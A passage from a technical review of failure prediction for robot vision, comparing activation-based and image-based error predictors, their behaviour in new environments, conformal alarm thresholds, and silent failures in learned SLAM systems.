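An activation-based predictor can be small because it starts from features that the network has already calculated. The monitor in *Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* (2026) has about 1.3 million parameters, 5% as many as the ResNet-50 it monitors. Activations also show how the network responded to the image. If a detector's wheel and windscreen channels respond strongly but the detector draws no box, the predictor can learn that this combination often means a missed car. An input-based predictor would have to learn from the image alone which cars that detector tends to miss.

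The disadvantages of activation-based prediction are that the predictor needs access to the network and works with only one set of weights. It also has to wait for the network to process the image, although it can use earlier frames to predict errors in later ones. In a test by Yatbaz and colleagues, TRIM predicted missed objects half a second ahead about as well as in the current frame (AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.692), perhaps because a detector that misses an object often keeps missing it.

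### Why activations cannot hold more information than the image

Let z be the image, h the activations of a frozen network, x̂ its output and e the error in that output. The network calculates h from z by a fixed rule, so a predictor that already makes perfect use of z gains nothing from h:

p(e | z, h) = p(e | z).

Information theory expresses the consequence through mutual information, I(e; a), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about e. If the output depends on the image only through h, then

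I(e; x̂) ≤ I(e; h) ≤ I(e; z).

This is the data-processing inequality. Each stage of processing can lose information about the error but can't create any.

Suppose a network that detects free ground produces the same activations in its late layers for an open doorway and a closed glass door, and reports a clear path for both. If half of such images show glass doors, a predictor that uses those activations can do no better than assign each image a 50% probability of failure. A predictor that uses the image could learn to look for the door handle and classify nearly all of the images correctly.

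*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* argues on similar grounds for predicting failure from activations rather than outputs. It hypothesizes that misclassified images cause abrupt changes from layer to layer, and that later processing masks these signs before they reach the output. The inequality allows for this, but it also means the activations may have lost signs of failure that were present in the image.

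The inequality describes ideal predictors, but a real one has to learn from a limited number of failures. An input-based predictor has to learn both what is in the scene and how the vision network will respond to it, starting from the roughly 2.8 million numbers in a 1,280 by 720 pixel colour image. Keser and Knoll's Layer Feature Attention predictor starts from just 3,840 channel averages, produced by a network that has already learned to recognise objects from many labelled images. Any advantage of activations over the complete input must therefore come from easier learning, and it should shrink as the number of labelled failures grows.

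Some of that advantage may be available from any well-trained network, not just the one that might fail. *ReAP* (2026) tested this idea on failures of OpenVLA, a network that controls a robot directly from images and instructions. A monitor that averaged the features of DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, scored 0.635 on the paper's main measure, compared with 0.622 for the best existing monitor. Adding a stage trained on examples of failure raised the score to 0.671.

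When plotted, this trained stage's features separated failed from successful attempts much more clearly than OpenVLA's internal features did. The comparison somewhat favors the trained stage, because OpenVLA's features had no equivalent training on failures. It also concerns a robot's actions rather than errors in its vision. Still, the scores suggest that an input-based predictor can get much of the benefit of ready-made features without access to the system it monitors.

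### When a system's internal values do add information

The argument depends on the predictor receiving everything the system receives. IVOA's predictor uses only the left image, while the stereo detector uses both, so a stereo matcher's internal values can contain information that the predictor's input lacks.

For each pixel in the left image, a typical stereo matcher calculates a cost for every possible shift, which measures how badly the two images match at that shift. The shift with the lowest cost determines the depth. *On the confidence of stereo matching in a deep-learning era* (Poggi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of stereo confidence by the information they use. One measure divides the second-smallest local minimum of the costs by the smallest. If these are 30 and 10, the ratio is 3 and the match is clear. On a wall of identical tiles they might be 11 and 10, a ratio of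 only 1.1. Another measure checks whether matching from right to left gives the same result. Some use only the left image, such as the strength of its horizontal changes in brightness.

A predictor that uses only the left image can learn to recognise the tiles, because the repeated pattern is visible there. It cannot detect dirt on the right lens, which also affects the matching costs. In principle, giving the predictor the right image as well would remove this disadvantage.

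SLAM is harder to fix, because its error depends on the map and on earlier estimates as well as the current images. Suppose a robot takes the same picture of a corridor twice. The first time, its map is good and it matches 200 points. The second time, the map is distorted and it matches only 15. A predictor that receives only the picture must output the same prediction both times.

IV-SLAM has this limitation because its predictor receives only the current image, while Rabiee and Biswas define the SLAM front end as a function of the current image and the previous features. The number of points matched to the map, which Du and colleagues used in their hand-written rule, would supply some of the missing information. So would the internal state of any neural network that carries information from one frame to the next.

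Some useful internal values add no information in this sense. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) recommends intermediate outputs because they are more compact than raw sensor data and more informative than the final output. One example is the number of feature points detected in an image, which is low when the camera faces a blank surface. A program can calculate that count from the image alone, so providing it only makes learning easier. The number of points matched to the map also depends on the map, so it can add information that the image lacks.

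Random choices inside a system have a similar effect. Many SLAM programs test random subsets of their matches to find outliers, and some stereo networks give a different answer on each run. Two runs on the same image can then have different errors, and the image doesn't show which random choices the program made.

### Tests on the same network

Few studies have compared input-based and activation-based predictors on the same network and data. The two clearest comparisons are both on segmentation, and neither was the main purpose of its study. The tests of Layer Feature Attention and TRIM did not include a predictor that used the raw input.

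The more detailed comparison comes from Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021), in *Triggering Failures*. Their predictor, ObsNet, estimates the probability that a segmentation network has labelled each pixel wrongly. It has the same layout as the segmentation network, SegNet, and receives the image along with feature maps from several of SegNet's layers. Besnier and colleagues trained it on 367 street images from a dataset called CamVid. They tested it on 233 more, each with a picture of an animal pasted in, and removed one part of the design at a time:

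| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Image and feature maps | 0.891 |
| Image and feature maps, without starting from SegNet's weights | 0.887 |
| Feature maps only | 0.882 |
| SegNet's output confidence | 0.832 |
| Image only | 0.744 |

Without the feature maps, the predictor did much worse than SegNet's own confidence. Removing the image made almost no difference, presumably because the feature maps already contained most of the useful information.

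The image-only predictor likely did poorly because 367 images, most of whose pixels SegNet labelled correctly, were too few for it to learn which features signal an error. Missing information can't explain the result. The predictor had the same layout as SegNet, and ObsNet normally starts from SegNet's weights. If this version did too, it could already calculate SegNet's activations from the image when its training began.

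SegNet misclassified about 18% of the test pixels. Each image contained only one animal, so many of these errors were probably ordinary, such as blurred boundaries between objects. The comparison doesn't separate ordinary errors from those caused by the animal. This matters because a predictor trained only on street scenes has no examples of a giraffe causing an error, whereas the giraffe may produce unusual activations.

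The other comparison had far more data. In *Introspective Failure Prediction for Semantic Image Segmentation*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) proposed training a separate model on a segmentation network's errors. Kuhn's doctoral thesis, *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes two versions of this predictor. The segmentation network, DeepLabV3+, has an encoder that turns the image into features and a decoder that turns the features into labels. One version reused the trained encoder and added a second decoder to predict errors, while the other learned everything from the image.

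Kuhn trained DeepLabV3+ on about 16,000 driving images and trained the predictor on the errors DeepLabV3+ made on another 16,000. In a preliminary test, reusing the DeepLabV3+ encoder in the predictor raised the AUROC by 4.8%. Kuhn reports that training the predictor from scratch consistently gave worse results, and used the shared encoder in all later experiments.

The gap is much smaller than ObsNet's, as expected if the advantage of activations shrinks with more data. However, the studies differ in their networks, images and types of error, so the amount of data may not be the reason. Part of Kuhn's 4.8% may come from extra training data, because the shared encoder had learned from the first 16,000 labelled images and the predictor trained from scratch had not. A better test would be to train both kinds of predictor on increasing numbers of failures from one network and check whether their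 scores converge.

*Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) provides more recent figures for depth networks, but its two predictors also differ in design and testing. One is a set of decision trees that predicts whether a depth network has been fooled in a region of an image. It uses measurements such as the region's texture and size, the network's confidence, and how much the predicted depth changes when the image is altered. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on networks that supplied none of its training examples. The other uses frozen features from the small version of Depth Anything V2 and reached 0.863 on images left out of its training.

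The decision trees' score shows that a predictor that doesn't use activations can work on new networks, which is impossible for one that depends on a particular network's channels. The two approaches scored similarly, but this doesn't show that they are equally good, because the decision trees were tested on a new network, which is harder. On networks and scenes that were both new, the decision trees scored 0.802.

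### Predictors that combine sources

ObsNet uses the image and the activations, but the image added only 0.009 to its AUROC. Combining sources seems to help more when they detect different failures. Kuhn averaged the segmentation predictor's failure probabilities with the uncertainty from an ensemble of five networks. On a scale that summarizes precision and recall, the predictor alone scored 0.44, the ensemble 0.41 and their average 0.48. Averaging the predictor with Monte Carlo dropout, which scored 0.37 alone, gave 0.47.

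In another experiment, Kuhn predicted when a human driver would have to take over from an automated car, up to seven seconds in advance. A predictor that used camera images was right 85.1% of the time. One that used the car's planned paths, which are an output of the driving system, was right 79.6% of the time. A third, based on the car's speed, steering and acceleration, reached 78.8%. Averaging the failure probabilities from all three raised accuracy to 89.1%. Kuhn trained the predictors separately because a single network might have relied on the images and ignored the weaker sources. These failures could come from any part of the driving system, so the result is not specific to vision.

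Giving a predictor more sources of information doesn't always improve it. In the lane-mapping test by Advani and colleagues, adding activations to a predictor that used the network's output slightly lowered its AUROC.

Poggi and colleagues note that no single confidence measure works best for every dataset and stereo algorithm, which led researchers to combine several measures with machine learning. The neural networks that Poggi and colleagues list use the matching costs, the resulting map of shifts, or both. Some also use the left image, and one uses all three, but none uses the image alone.

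*Synthesize then Compare* (2020) combines the image and the output differently. A generator network creates a new image from the segmentation, and a comparison network compares it with the original. If the segmentation network labelled a cyclist as road, the new image shows empty road where the original shows a cyclist. The comparison network then predicts which pixels are mislabelled and how accurate the segmentation is for each category. This method doesn't need activations, but it has to generate a new image for each input.

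The predictors above leave the vision network frozen. *FSNet* (2021) instead trains the segmentation network and the failure predictor together, so the segmentation network can learn features that also help predict its errors. Joint training could make the segmentation worse, so the paper compares its accuracy with that of a segmentation network trained separately.

### Choosing between them

The choice may depend on whether the robot's builder can access the vision system's internal values. A company that buys its segmentation from a contractor may receive only the outputs, in which case Kuhn recommends training the predictor from the image. Another option is to combine the image with the finished output, as Bramlage and Curio do with depth maps. Hand-written programs often allow more access, and a builder can usually record the match counts of an open-source SLAM program or the matching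 costs of a stereo matcher.

On a small computer, an activation-based predictor has the advantage if the vision network has to run anyway, but a large predictor can still add a lot of computation. ObsNet is as large as the network it monitors and roughly doubles the computation, whereas Kuhn's design adds only a decoder. An input-based predictor can save time if it rejects enough images before a slow network processes them. Suppose the network takes 80 milliseconds per image and the predictor takes 8. If the predictor rejects a quarter of the images, the average time falls to 8 + 0.75 × 80 = 68 milliseconds. If it rejects only 5%, the average rises to 84 milliseconds.

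Input-based prediction has an advantage when engineers often retrain the vision network. After an update, an input-based predictor still receives the same kind of data, and what it learned about glare or blank walls may remain useful while engineers fine-tune the predictor. An activation-based predictor may receive numbers whose meaning has changed, so engineers should switch it off until they have retrained it. This retraining can take little extra work, because relabelling stored images with the new network also produces the new activations.

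Activations are most useful when labelled failures are scarce. A robot with a reference sensor can collect millions of labels, as IVOA did, and may have enough to learn from images. Segmentation researchers depend on people to label pixels, and better networks make fewer errors to learn from. The supplement to *Triggering Failures* illustrates this with ConfidNet, an earlier failure predictor. On one driving dataset, ConfidNet predicted SegNet's errors better than SegNet's output confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.819 against 0.801. With the more recent DeepLabV3+, it did slightly worse than output confidence (0.809 against 0.814).

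Besnier and colleagues deal with the shortage by creating failures. They choose a random shape in a training image and change the pixels inside it very slightly, in the direction that most increases the segmentation network's error. ObsNet then trains on the resulting mistakes. This raised its AUROC from 0.891 to 0.909 on the CamVid images, from 0.897 to 0.927 on a set of simulated streets, and from 0.817 to 0.828 on real driving images. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) describes a generator called Robusta that produces images with unfamiliar objects. ObsNet detected such objects better after training on these images than after its standard training.

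When Besnier and colleagues used the altered images to train the segmentation network itself, as critics of ALERT would suggest, the share of pixels it labelled correctly on CamVid fell from 81.8% to 73.9%. Training a separate predictor on the same alterations left the segmentation unchanged. However, their method requires access to the network during training, because it calculates how each pixel affects the error. A company that receives only a contractor's outputs would have to create failures another way, such as by adding glare or blur to its own images and recording what goes wrong.

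## Tests in environments the predictor was not trained on

A failure predictor can encounter unfamiliar data in three ways. The robot may take new routes through a place in the training data, where the images are new but the floors, lamps and walls are the same. It may move to a new place, with surfaces and lighting that are not in the training data. Or someone may fit a different camera or retrain the vision network while the robot stays in the same place.

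Most of the tests in the earlier sections covered only new routes. IVOA's test drives crossed the same types of terrain as its training drives. Yatbaz and colleagues held out whole scenes to test TRIM, but all the scenes came from one dataset. Keser and Knoll trained and tested Layer Feature Attention separately on KITTI and on BDD100K, but never trained a predictor on one dataset and tested it on the other. Switching datasets might well have hurt performance, since the predictor relied mainly on the backbone's second stage on KITTI and on its third stage on BDD100K. Tests like these are a fair guide to how a predictor will perform in a building where the robot has worked for months, but not in a building that is new to it.

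### Why both models can be wrong together

Suppose a depth network and its failure predictor were both trained in a city of brick buildings, and the robot then reaches an office block covered in mirrored glass. The glass reflects the street, so the network detects open road where there is a wall. The reflection also resembles the open streets in the predictor's training data, where the network's errors were small, so the predictor wrongly predicts a small error here too.

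Training adjusts the predictor's output for images like those in the training set and does not constrain its output for other images. A Gaussian process becomes more uncertain when it has no relevant examples, but an ordinary neural network has no such tendency.

Separately trained networks tend to fail on the same images. From HAMMER, a set of indoor images, *What the Averages Hide* (2026) selected 212 on which most of 11 depth networks had failed. It then tested five networks not used in the selection, which failed on 79% to 92% of the selected images and 4% to 24% of the other 563. The selected images come from only a few scenes, so they are weaker evidence than 212 independent images would be. A failure predictor also has a different task from a depth network and may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a second network as an independent check, particularly if it was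 trained on the same images.

### A depth network in a new neighbourhood

In their 2023 article, Rabiee and Biswas tested a failure predictor for GA-Net, a learned stereo network. A simulated car collected the images in the AirSim simulator, which supplies the true depth of every pixel, including on glass, where a real depth camera leaves gaps. GA-Net and its predictor were trained on the same drives through a simulated city. The tests used new routes through that city, in the same weather, and a simulated neighbourhood where neither model had been trained.

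The predictor competed with an ensemble of three GA-Nets and with Monte Carlo dropout, which used three passes per image. Both of these give a standard deviation σ for the depth of each pixel, whereas the test required the probability of an error above 1 metre. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the conversion is

P(error > 1 m) = 1 − erf(1/(√2 σ)),

where erf is a standard function that gives the share of a normal distribution within a certain distance of its centre. A standard deviation of 0.5 metres gives a failure probability of about 5%, 1 metre gives 32%, and 2 metres gives 62%. The probability passes 50% only when σ reaches about 1.5 metres.

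Three copies of a network trained on the same images presumably rarely disagree by that much. Rabiee and Biswas therefore added a fixed variance to the spread, tuning the variance on the training images. They also ran both methods without the tuning. The table gives each score for the city first, then for the neighbourhood. A lower likelihood score is better.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Likelihood score |
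|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 0.633 → 0.616 | 0.870 → 0.816 | 0.687 → 0.652 | −0.872 → −0.806 |
| Three predictors, averaged | – → 0.609 | – → 0.831 | – → 0.640 | – → −0.808 |
| Ensemble | 0.664 → 0.673 | 0.853 → 0.827 | 0.720 → 0.720 | −0.818 → −0.770 |
| Ensemble, untuned | 0.855 → 0.970 | 0.572 → 0.500 | 0.616 → 0.488 | −0.619 → −0.529 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.590 → 0.631 | 0.800 → 0.812 | 0.626 → 0.672 | −0.785 → −0.750 |
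| Monte Carlo dropout, untuned | 0.988 → 0.976 | 0.500 → 0.500 | 0.494 → 0.488 | −0.619 → −0.529 |

According to the article's text, accuracy fell for all methods in the neighbourhood. The F1 score did fall for the predictor, but it stayed about the same for the tuned ensemble and rose for tuned dropout.

The untuned dropout row helps to explain the discrepancy. This method flagged almost no failures and yet has a recall of exactly 0.5. That is what one gets by averaging over two classes, with a recall of 0% for failures and 100% for successes. On this reading its other scores imply that about 2.5% of the pixels were failures in the city and 4.7% in the neighbourhood. GA-Net, in other words, failed almost twice as often in the new place. The scores for the failure class alone then follow from the published averages:

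| Method | Failures caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure predictor | 80% → 74% | 5.5% → 11% | 27% → 25% |
| Three predictors, averaged | – → 79% | – → 13% | – → 23% |
| Ensemble | 74% → 72% | 3.8% → 6.3% | 34% → 36% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 67% → 72% | 7.4% → 9.3% | 19% → 28% |

When failures are more common, a larger share of alarms is correct, even if the method is no better at telling failures from successes. This raises F1 in the neighbourhood, where failures were more common than in the city. If the neighbourhood had had the city's failure rate, with its catch and false-alarm rates unchanged, F1 there would have been about 0.59 for the predictor, 0.65 for the ensemble and 0.61 for dropout. All three scores would then have fallen from city to neighbourhood, consistent with the text, and the predictor's would have fallen the most. Its false-alarm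 rate doubled while it caught fewer failures.

The predictor still had the best likelihood score, but its lead over the ensemble shrank from 0.054 to 0.036. That lead is hard to interpret because the negative log likelihood of a yes-or-no outcome can't fall below zero, yet the article reports negative values without giving the formula behind them.

The predictor's clearer advantage is that it needs less time and memory. It took 17 milliseconds per image and 17 megabytes, against 245 milliseconds and 222 megabytes for either alternative. If those 245 milliseconds cover three full passes, one pass takes about 82, and the robot needs one pass anyway to get its depth map. GA-Net with the predictor would then take about 98 milliseconds in total. The ensemble would take two and a half times as long, rather than fifteen times, so the predictor still saves a lot of time for a small robot.

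The training environment and the test neighbourhood came from the same simulator, with the same simulated cameras and light rendering. The neighbourhood had new streets and objects, but the sensor noise, lens and image processing did not change. Moving between two real buildings could change more than this test did.

### Remembering where the system failed

Cars and delivery robots drive the same routes repeatedly, so a robot could record where its vision went wrong. Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017) did this for a car's pedestrian detector in *Learn from experience*. For each location, the car records how many detections were right on earlier trips and how many were false or missing.

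The car starts with a flat prior, which treats every success rate at a location as equally plausible. After the detector has been right k times out of n there, the belief about its true success rate θ is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. The car calculates the probability that θ is below a chosen standard, such as 0.6. If the detector has mistaken a bicycle rack for a pedestrian on all three earlier visits, that probability is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. After five correct detections and no mistakes, it is 0.6⁶, or 5%. If both kinds of wrong decision are equally bad, the car hands over to its driver when the probability exceeds one half.

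One version of the method, LOC, uses every past observation near the car's GPS position. The other, APP, uses only those from images that look like the current one, so at night it relies mostly on earlier night drives. LOC needs no current image, so it can mark the difficult stretches before the trip begins. Advance warning matters because, according to research that Gurău and colleagues cite, drivers can take up to 15 seconds to resume control and 40 to stabilize the car.

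Gurău and colleagues drove one route in Milton Keynes eight times over six months, 60 kilometres in all, and predicted each drive from the other seven. A lidar-based detector supplied the labels. They tested an older detector based on hand-designed features and a neural network, and counted a frame as a failure if it contained even one wrong or missing detection. With a standard of 0.6 and equal costs, the results as shares of all frames were:

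| Detector and method | Handed over needlessly | Drove itself despite an error | Drove itself, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector, LOC | 51.4% | 1.4% | 6.6% |
| Older detector, APP | 27.7% | 12.4% | 41.3% |
| Neural network, LOC | 39.7% | 6.9% | 16.6% |
| Neural network, APP | 30.7% | 14.1% | 32.7% |

These gains are modest. The table implies that the older detector made an error in about 43% of frames, so a car that always drove itself would have made the wrong decision that often. APP made the wrong decision in 40% of frames and LOC in 53%. APP was somewhat good at selecting when the car should drive itself, since 30% of the frames in which it did so contained an error, compared with 43% overall. Visual similarity also helped when the car drove itself the same distance under both versions. With the older detector and the car driving itself half the time, APP let it drive despite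 an error in 15.9% of frames and LOC in 18.4%.

The decisions also changed too often for a real driver. In one setting, the car travelled an average of 1 metre before the decision changed.

In a new place, the method has no record to draw on. Its flat prior puts the probability of a success rate below 0.6 at exactly 60%, so the car hands over control everywhere. With a standard of 0.4, it would drive itself everywhere. The decision depends only on the chosen standard, whatever the street is like. IVOA's predictor can apply what it learned about wet tile in one building to wet tile in the next. But the record can't be misled by a resemblance between places, and it picks up oddities, such as the bicycle rack, that a general predictor may never learn. IVOA's predictor therefore seems better suited to a robot's first visits to a place, and the record to later ones.

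### Moving between datasets

Depth networks often do badly on a new dataset. *ROVR-Open-Dataset* (2025) used its own recordings to test networks trained on KITTI and two other driving datasets, and the networks' accuracy fell severely. Three quite different designs dropped to about the same level. A failure predictor used with such a network in a new environment has many more failures to catch, and most of them may be of kinds missing from its training data.

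The most encouraging test of an activation-based predictor is from 2020. Rahman and colleagues used three driving datasets in their study of ten-frame windows: KITTI, BDD and Waymo. They trained the object detector on one, the predictor on the detector's errors on a second, and tested both on a third. The detector suffered from the moves. Faster R-CNN trained on KITTI had a mean average precision of 66% there, 45% on BDD and 44% on Waymo. The predictor nevertheless ranked windows well in every combination:

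| Detector trained on | Predictor trained on | Tested on | AUROC, all layers | AUROC, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD | KITTI | Waymo | 0.873 | 0.644 |
| BDD | Waymo | KITTI | 0.891 | 0.589 |
| KITTI | BDD | Waymo | 0.892 | 0.610 |
| KITTI | Waymo | BDD | 0.929 | 0.560 |

The order of training probably helped. The second dataset was unfamiliar to the detector, so the predictor could learn what the activations look like when the detector processes unfamiliar images. GA-Net's predictor had no such examples to learn from, because it was trained on the same images as GA-Net. Rahman and colleagues also added artificial fog, snow and rain to their training images.

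They didn't train and test a predictor on the same dataset, so we don't know how much performance drops on a new one. The drop may be large for the last layer alone. In their per-frame study, last-layer statistics reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90 within one dataset, although that study used different features and a different definition of failure.

*Less Than Meets the Eye* is a recent paper that predicts failure with decision trees, without reading activations. The trees reached an AUROC of 0.891 on new depth networks across all scene categories. In one test, discarding the 30% of inputs about which the trees were least confident cut the failure rate from 35.0% to 18.7%. A perfect ranking would have cut it to about 7%, so the trees achieved a little under 60% of the possible improvement. The spread of predictions from twelve depth networks was a much weaker signal, with an AUROC of 0.62 on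 scenes in the sheets category and 0.60 on those in the posters category. The comparison slightly favors the trees, because failures are harder to distinguish from successes within one category than across a mixture. Still, the result is consistent with the networks agreeing on the same wrong answer.

A predictor can also fail in a new environment because its labels depended on the old sensor. The reflection label of Ali and colleagues is the extreme case, because the predictor had largely learned where a depth camera leaves gaps. Their label for object boundaries did better, but its AUROC still fell from 0.85 on the NYU test images to 0.69 on iBims-1. On NYU, the label's inputs and the annotations used the same reference depth, so some agreement was built in, whereas people drew the iBims-1 edges by hand.

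### A new camera or a new vision system

Changing the camera alters the noise, colours and lens distortion of every image. The best recent evidence that an error model can still work after such a change comes from *MAC-I²* (Fei, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Its model was trained only on synthetic images but gave accurate uncertainties for a real drone's motion, in both translation and rotation. Geometry probably helps, because the network only has to estimate how many pixels a match may be off by, and the known camera model converts that into uncertainty about the motion.

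Alarm thresholds transfer less reliably than a predictor's ranking of images. *Confidently Lost* (2026), a study of SLAM in very dim light, found that a warning score could separate good runs from bad ones within one camera's recordings, but the threshold did not carry over to another camera. A robot builder who changes the camera should therefore expect to set the threshold again, even if the predictor still ranks images well.

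*What the Averages Hide* describes failures that depth networks share. Images on which one network fails usually make the next one fail too, so an input-based predictor that has learned which images are hard should remain useful if the vision system changes instead of the environment.

### Ensembles of predictors and recalibration

One predictor can be overconfident in a new place, but disagreement among several might reveal the problem. Rabiee and Biswas trained three predictors for GA-Net and averaged their probabilities. In the neighbourhood, the average caught about 79% of failures instead of 74%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 11% to 13%, and the likelihood score barely changed. They did not use the disagreement itself as a warning, which would have tested the idea more directly. Three predictors trained on the same city may also share its gaps, just as three depth networks do.

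Recalibration corrects the size of the stated uncertainty while leaving the ranking of outputs mostly unchanged. In *Bayesian Optimization Meets Laplace Approximation for Robotic Introspection*, Humt, Lee and Triebel (2020) treated a trained classifier's weights as uncertain and averaged its answers over 30 random variations of them. An automatic search chose how widely to vary the weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 4.57% to 0.18%, while accuracy rose slightly. But the search and the evaluation used images from the same source, and apparently the same images, so the result is evidence that the method can correct overconfidence on familiar data.

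Fei and colleagues' model of a drone's inertial sensor predicted errors that were too small on flights outside its training set. They therefore split the training flights in two, trained the whole network on the first part, then froze most of it and adjusted only the uncertainty output on the second. The network had not fitted the second part, so its errors there were of realistic size. On five unseen flights, the adjusted uncertainties followed the actual errors, while those of an earlier model, AirIMU, were too small.

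Holding out flights is a simple way to correct for overfitting, and it would suit most of the predictors in this field. However, the held-out flights came from the same drone as the training flights, and this method can't provide examples of the errors that a different environment would cause.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets an alarm threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution. Suppose a builder wants false alarms on at most 10% of successful runs. The builder records the robot's highest risk score from each of 99 successful runs and sets the threshold at the 90th score in ascending order. If the next successful run is of the same kind as these 99, its highest score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions among them. It exceeds the threshold in ten of those positions, so the false-alarm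 rate is 10%. The guarantee holds even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor will miss most failures.

The argument depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the old and new runs carries no information. Moving the robot to a new building violates this assumption. If every score there is a little higher because the corridors are darker, 40% of successful runs might set off the alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses thresholds of this kind for a two-armed robot, and warns that changes in the surroundings, worn hardware or drifting sensors can invalidate them.

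Several methods relax the assumption. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) assumes that the new data differ from the old by no more than a known amount, and tightens the threshold to allow for the difference. One measure of the difference is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. If it is at most 0.05, a false-alarm rate of 10% can rise to no more than 15%. The bound is hard to know before the robot has been to the new place. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, instead estimate how much the guarantee weakens by using unlabelled data, which a robot can collect within minutes of arriving.

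The most thorough robot test concerns place recognition, in which a robot compares its current images with stored ones to find out where it is. Accepting a false match can ruin the map. In *SAFEVPR*, Sier, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds under some conditions to keep false matches below 10% of accepted matches, then tested them under another condition. They did this for 23 combinations drawn from three retrieval networks and three outdoor datasets with changes of weather, season and time of day.

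With the usual score, the overall similarity of the two images, and a single threshold for all matches, the system exceeded the limit in 9 of the 23 combinations. Sier and colleagues replaced that score with the share of small image patches that match each other in both directions, and set a separate threshold for each fifth of the scores. The system then stayed within the limit in all 23 combinations. On average, 1.4% of the matches it accepted were false, and it accepted 75% of the correct ones.

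They explain the difference by writing the share of false matches among those accepted in the new conditions as the share during calibration plus a drift, ε. If 4% were false during calibration and the limit is 10%, the system can tolerate a drift of up to 6 percentage points. The largest drift was 4.9 points for patch matching and 35.8 for overall similarity.

AUROC doesn't measure this drift. AnyLoc ranked matches about as well as patch matching did (0.947 against 0.948), but with the same separate thresholds it met the limit in only 15 of 20 combinations, while patch matching met it in all 20. Similarly, in the cross-dataset results of Rahman and colleagues, the predictor might rank windows well on Waymo and still need a different alarm threshold there.

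The worst-performing score came from a small network that Sier and colleagues trained to judge the matches. It improved retrieval under familiar conditions, but under new ones its confidence kept false matches below a 5% limit in only one of six combinations. Five standard repairs, including recalibration and reweighting the calibration data to resemble the new data, did not change that figure. This is a discouraging result for learned failure predictors, although the network had only 118,000 parameters and its task was not error prediction as Rabiee and Biswas define it.

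Moving to a different dataset was harder even for patch matching. When the thresholds came only from the other datasets, the system stayed within the limit in 20 of the 23 combinations, but it accepted more than 5% of the matches in only 14 of those 20. All three violations occurred on a university campus with the same retrieval network. On city and suburban streets, even matches with low scores had usually been correct, so the calibration allowed the system to accept some of them. Over 90% of the campus matches fell in that low range, and more than 30% of those were false. As a result, 24% to 33% of the accepted matches were false.

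On a railway line through snow and forest, the system accepted none of 9,657 matches from any of the retrieval networks, so it avoided wrong matches but was of no use there.

Rejecting doubtful matches improved the robot's map. Across 23 runs, the filter cut the number of false matches accepted from 5,952 to 201 and the median position error from 95.5 to 9.7 metres. Adding a loss function that limits the influence of outliers, as in ORB-SLAM3, lowered the error to 65.3 metres without the filter and 4.9 metres with it, so the filter and the loss function evidently catch different mistakes.

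### Labelling on site

The most reliable way to prepare for a new place is to collect labels there. Sier and colleagues recommend setting aside a small amount of local data whenever a robot changes datasets. In their experiments, every run with 700 labelled examples met a useful standard of coverage, as did 93% of runs with 400. With smaller samples, the system rejected more matches but hardly ever broke the limit. These examples came from other conditions on the same datasets, so the figures are only a rough guide to a new site. They also cover only the setting of five thresholds. Training a predictor takes far more data, and IVOA used 6 million image patches.

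A builder could therefore reset the alarm threshold after the first few hours in a new building and retrain the predictor later, once the logs are large enough. If only a few robots in the fleet carry a lidar, one of those could enter the building first. Rabiee and Biswas also suggest using the robot's planner to send it to informative places, instead of logging whatever it happens to pass.

The GA-Net experiment did not measure how quickly local labels help, but it could have done so by retraining the predictor on part of the neighbourhood data and testing it on the rest. That would show whether it takes an hour or a month of driving to correct the doubled false-alarm rate.

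A robot gets local labels only after it has driven past the hazard, and some it never gets. Sier and colleagues ruled out methods that adjust the threshold continuously, because a robot that is trying to find its position can't tell at the time whether it accepted a false match. A robot with a lidar can often tell within a second. One with only cameras may have to wait until later images are inconsistent with the match, which can take a long time in a corridor of identical doors.

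## Failure analyses: silent errors in SLAM and monitors that missed them

Hand-written SLAM programs avoid some silent failures because they stop when they have too few matches. *ORB-SLAM3* (2020) describes a version that combines a camera with an IMU and enters a "visually lost" state when it tracks fewer than 15 map points. Cioffi and Scaramuzza used only a camera and set the limit at 7 consistent matches. With fewer, the program tries to match an older reference image, and if that also fails, it reports that tracking is lost. Learned systems such as DROID-SLAM instead keep producing positions, as they did when frames were missing from the racing-drone recordings.

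Standard benchmarks have given researchers little reason to measure this difference. *The SLAM Confidence Trap* (Sansoni and Tosetti, 2026) describes how early SLAM researchers plotted the uncertainty of each estimate and tested whether it matched the real error. After two influential benchmarks appeared in 2012, the error of the finished path became the main measure of success. That measure doesn't reward a program for reporting high uncertainty when its estimate is wrong.

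### Counting tracking loss and drift separately

In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) first recorded whether each system returned a usable path, then measured its error. They tested ORB-SLAM2, the predecessor of ORB-SLAM3, and two learned trackers, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, on 115 altered versions of one KITTI drive. Some alterations, such as noise or blur, ignored the scene's layout. Others used its depth, so that fog hid distant objects more than near ones. A third group combined two effects, such as rain and changed contrast.

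ORB-SLAM2 returned no usable path in 39 of 101 attempts, and never returned one when the images contained snow or either of two kinds of random noise. DPVO and DROID-SLAM returned a path every time, but they often failed silently under the depth-based and combined alterations, with errors above 100 metres.

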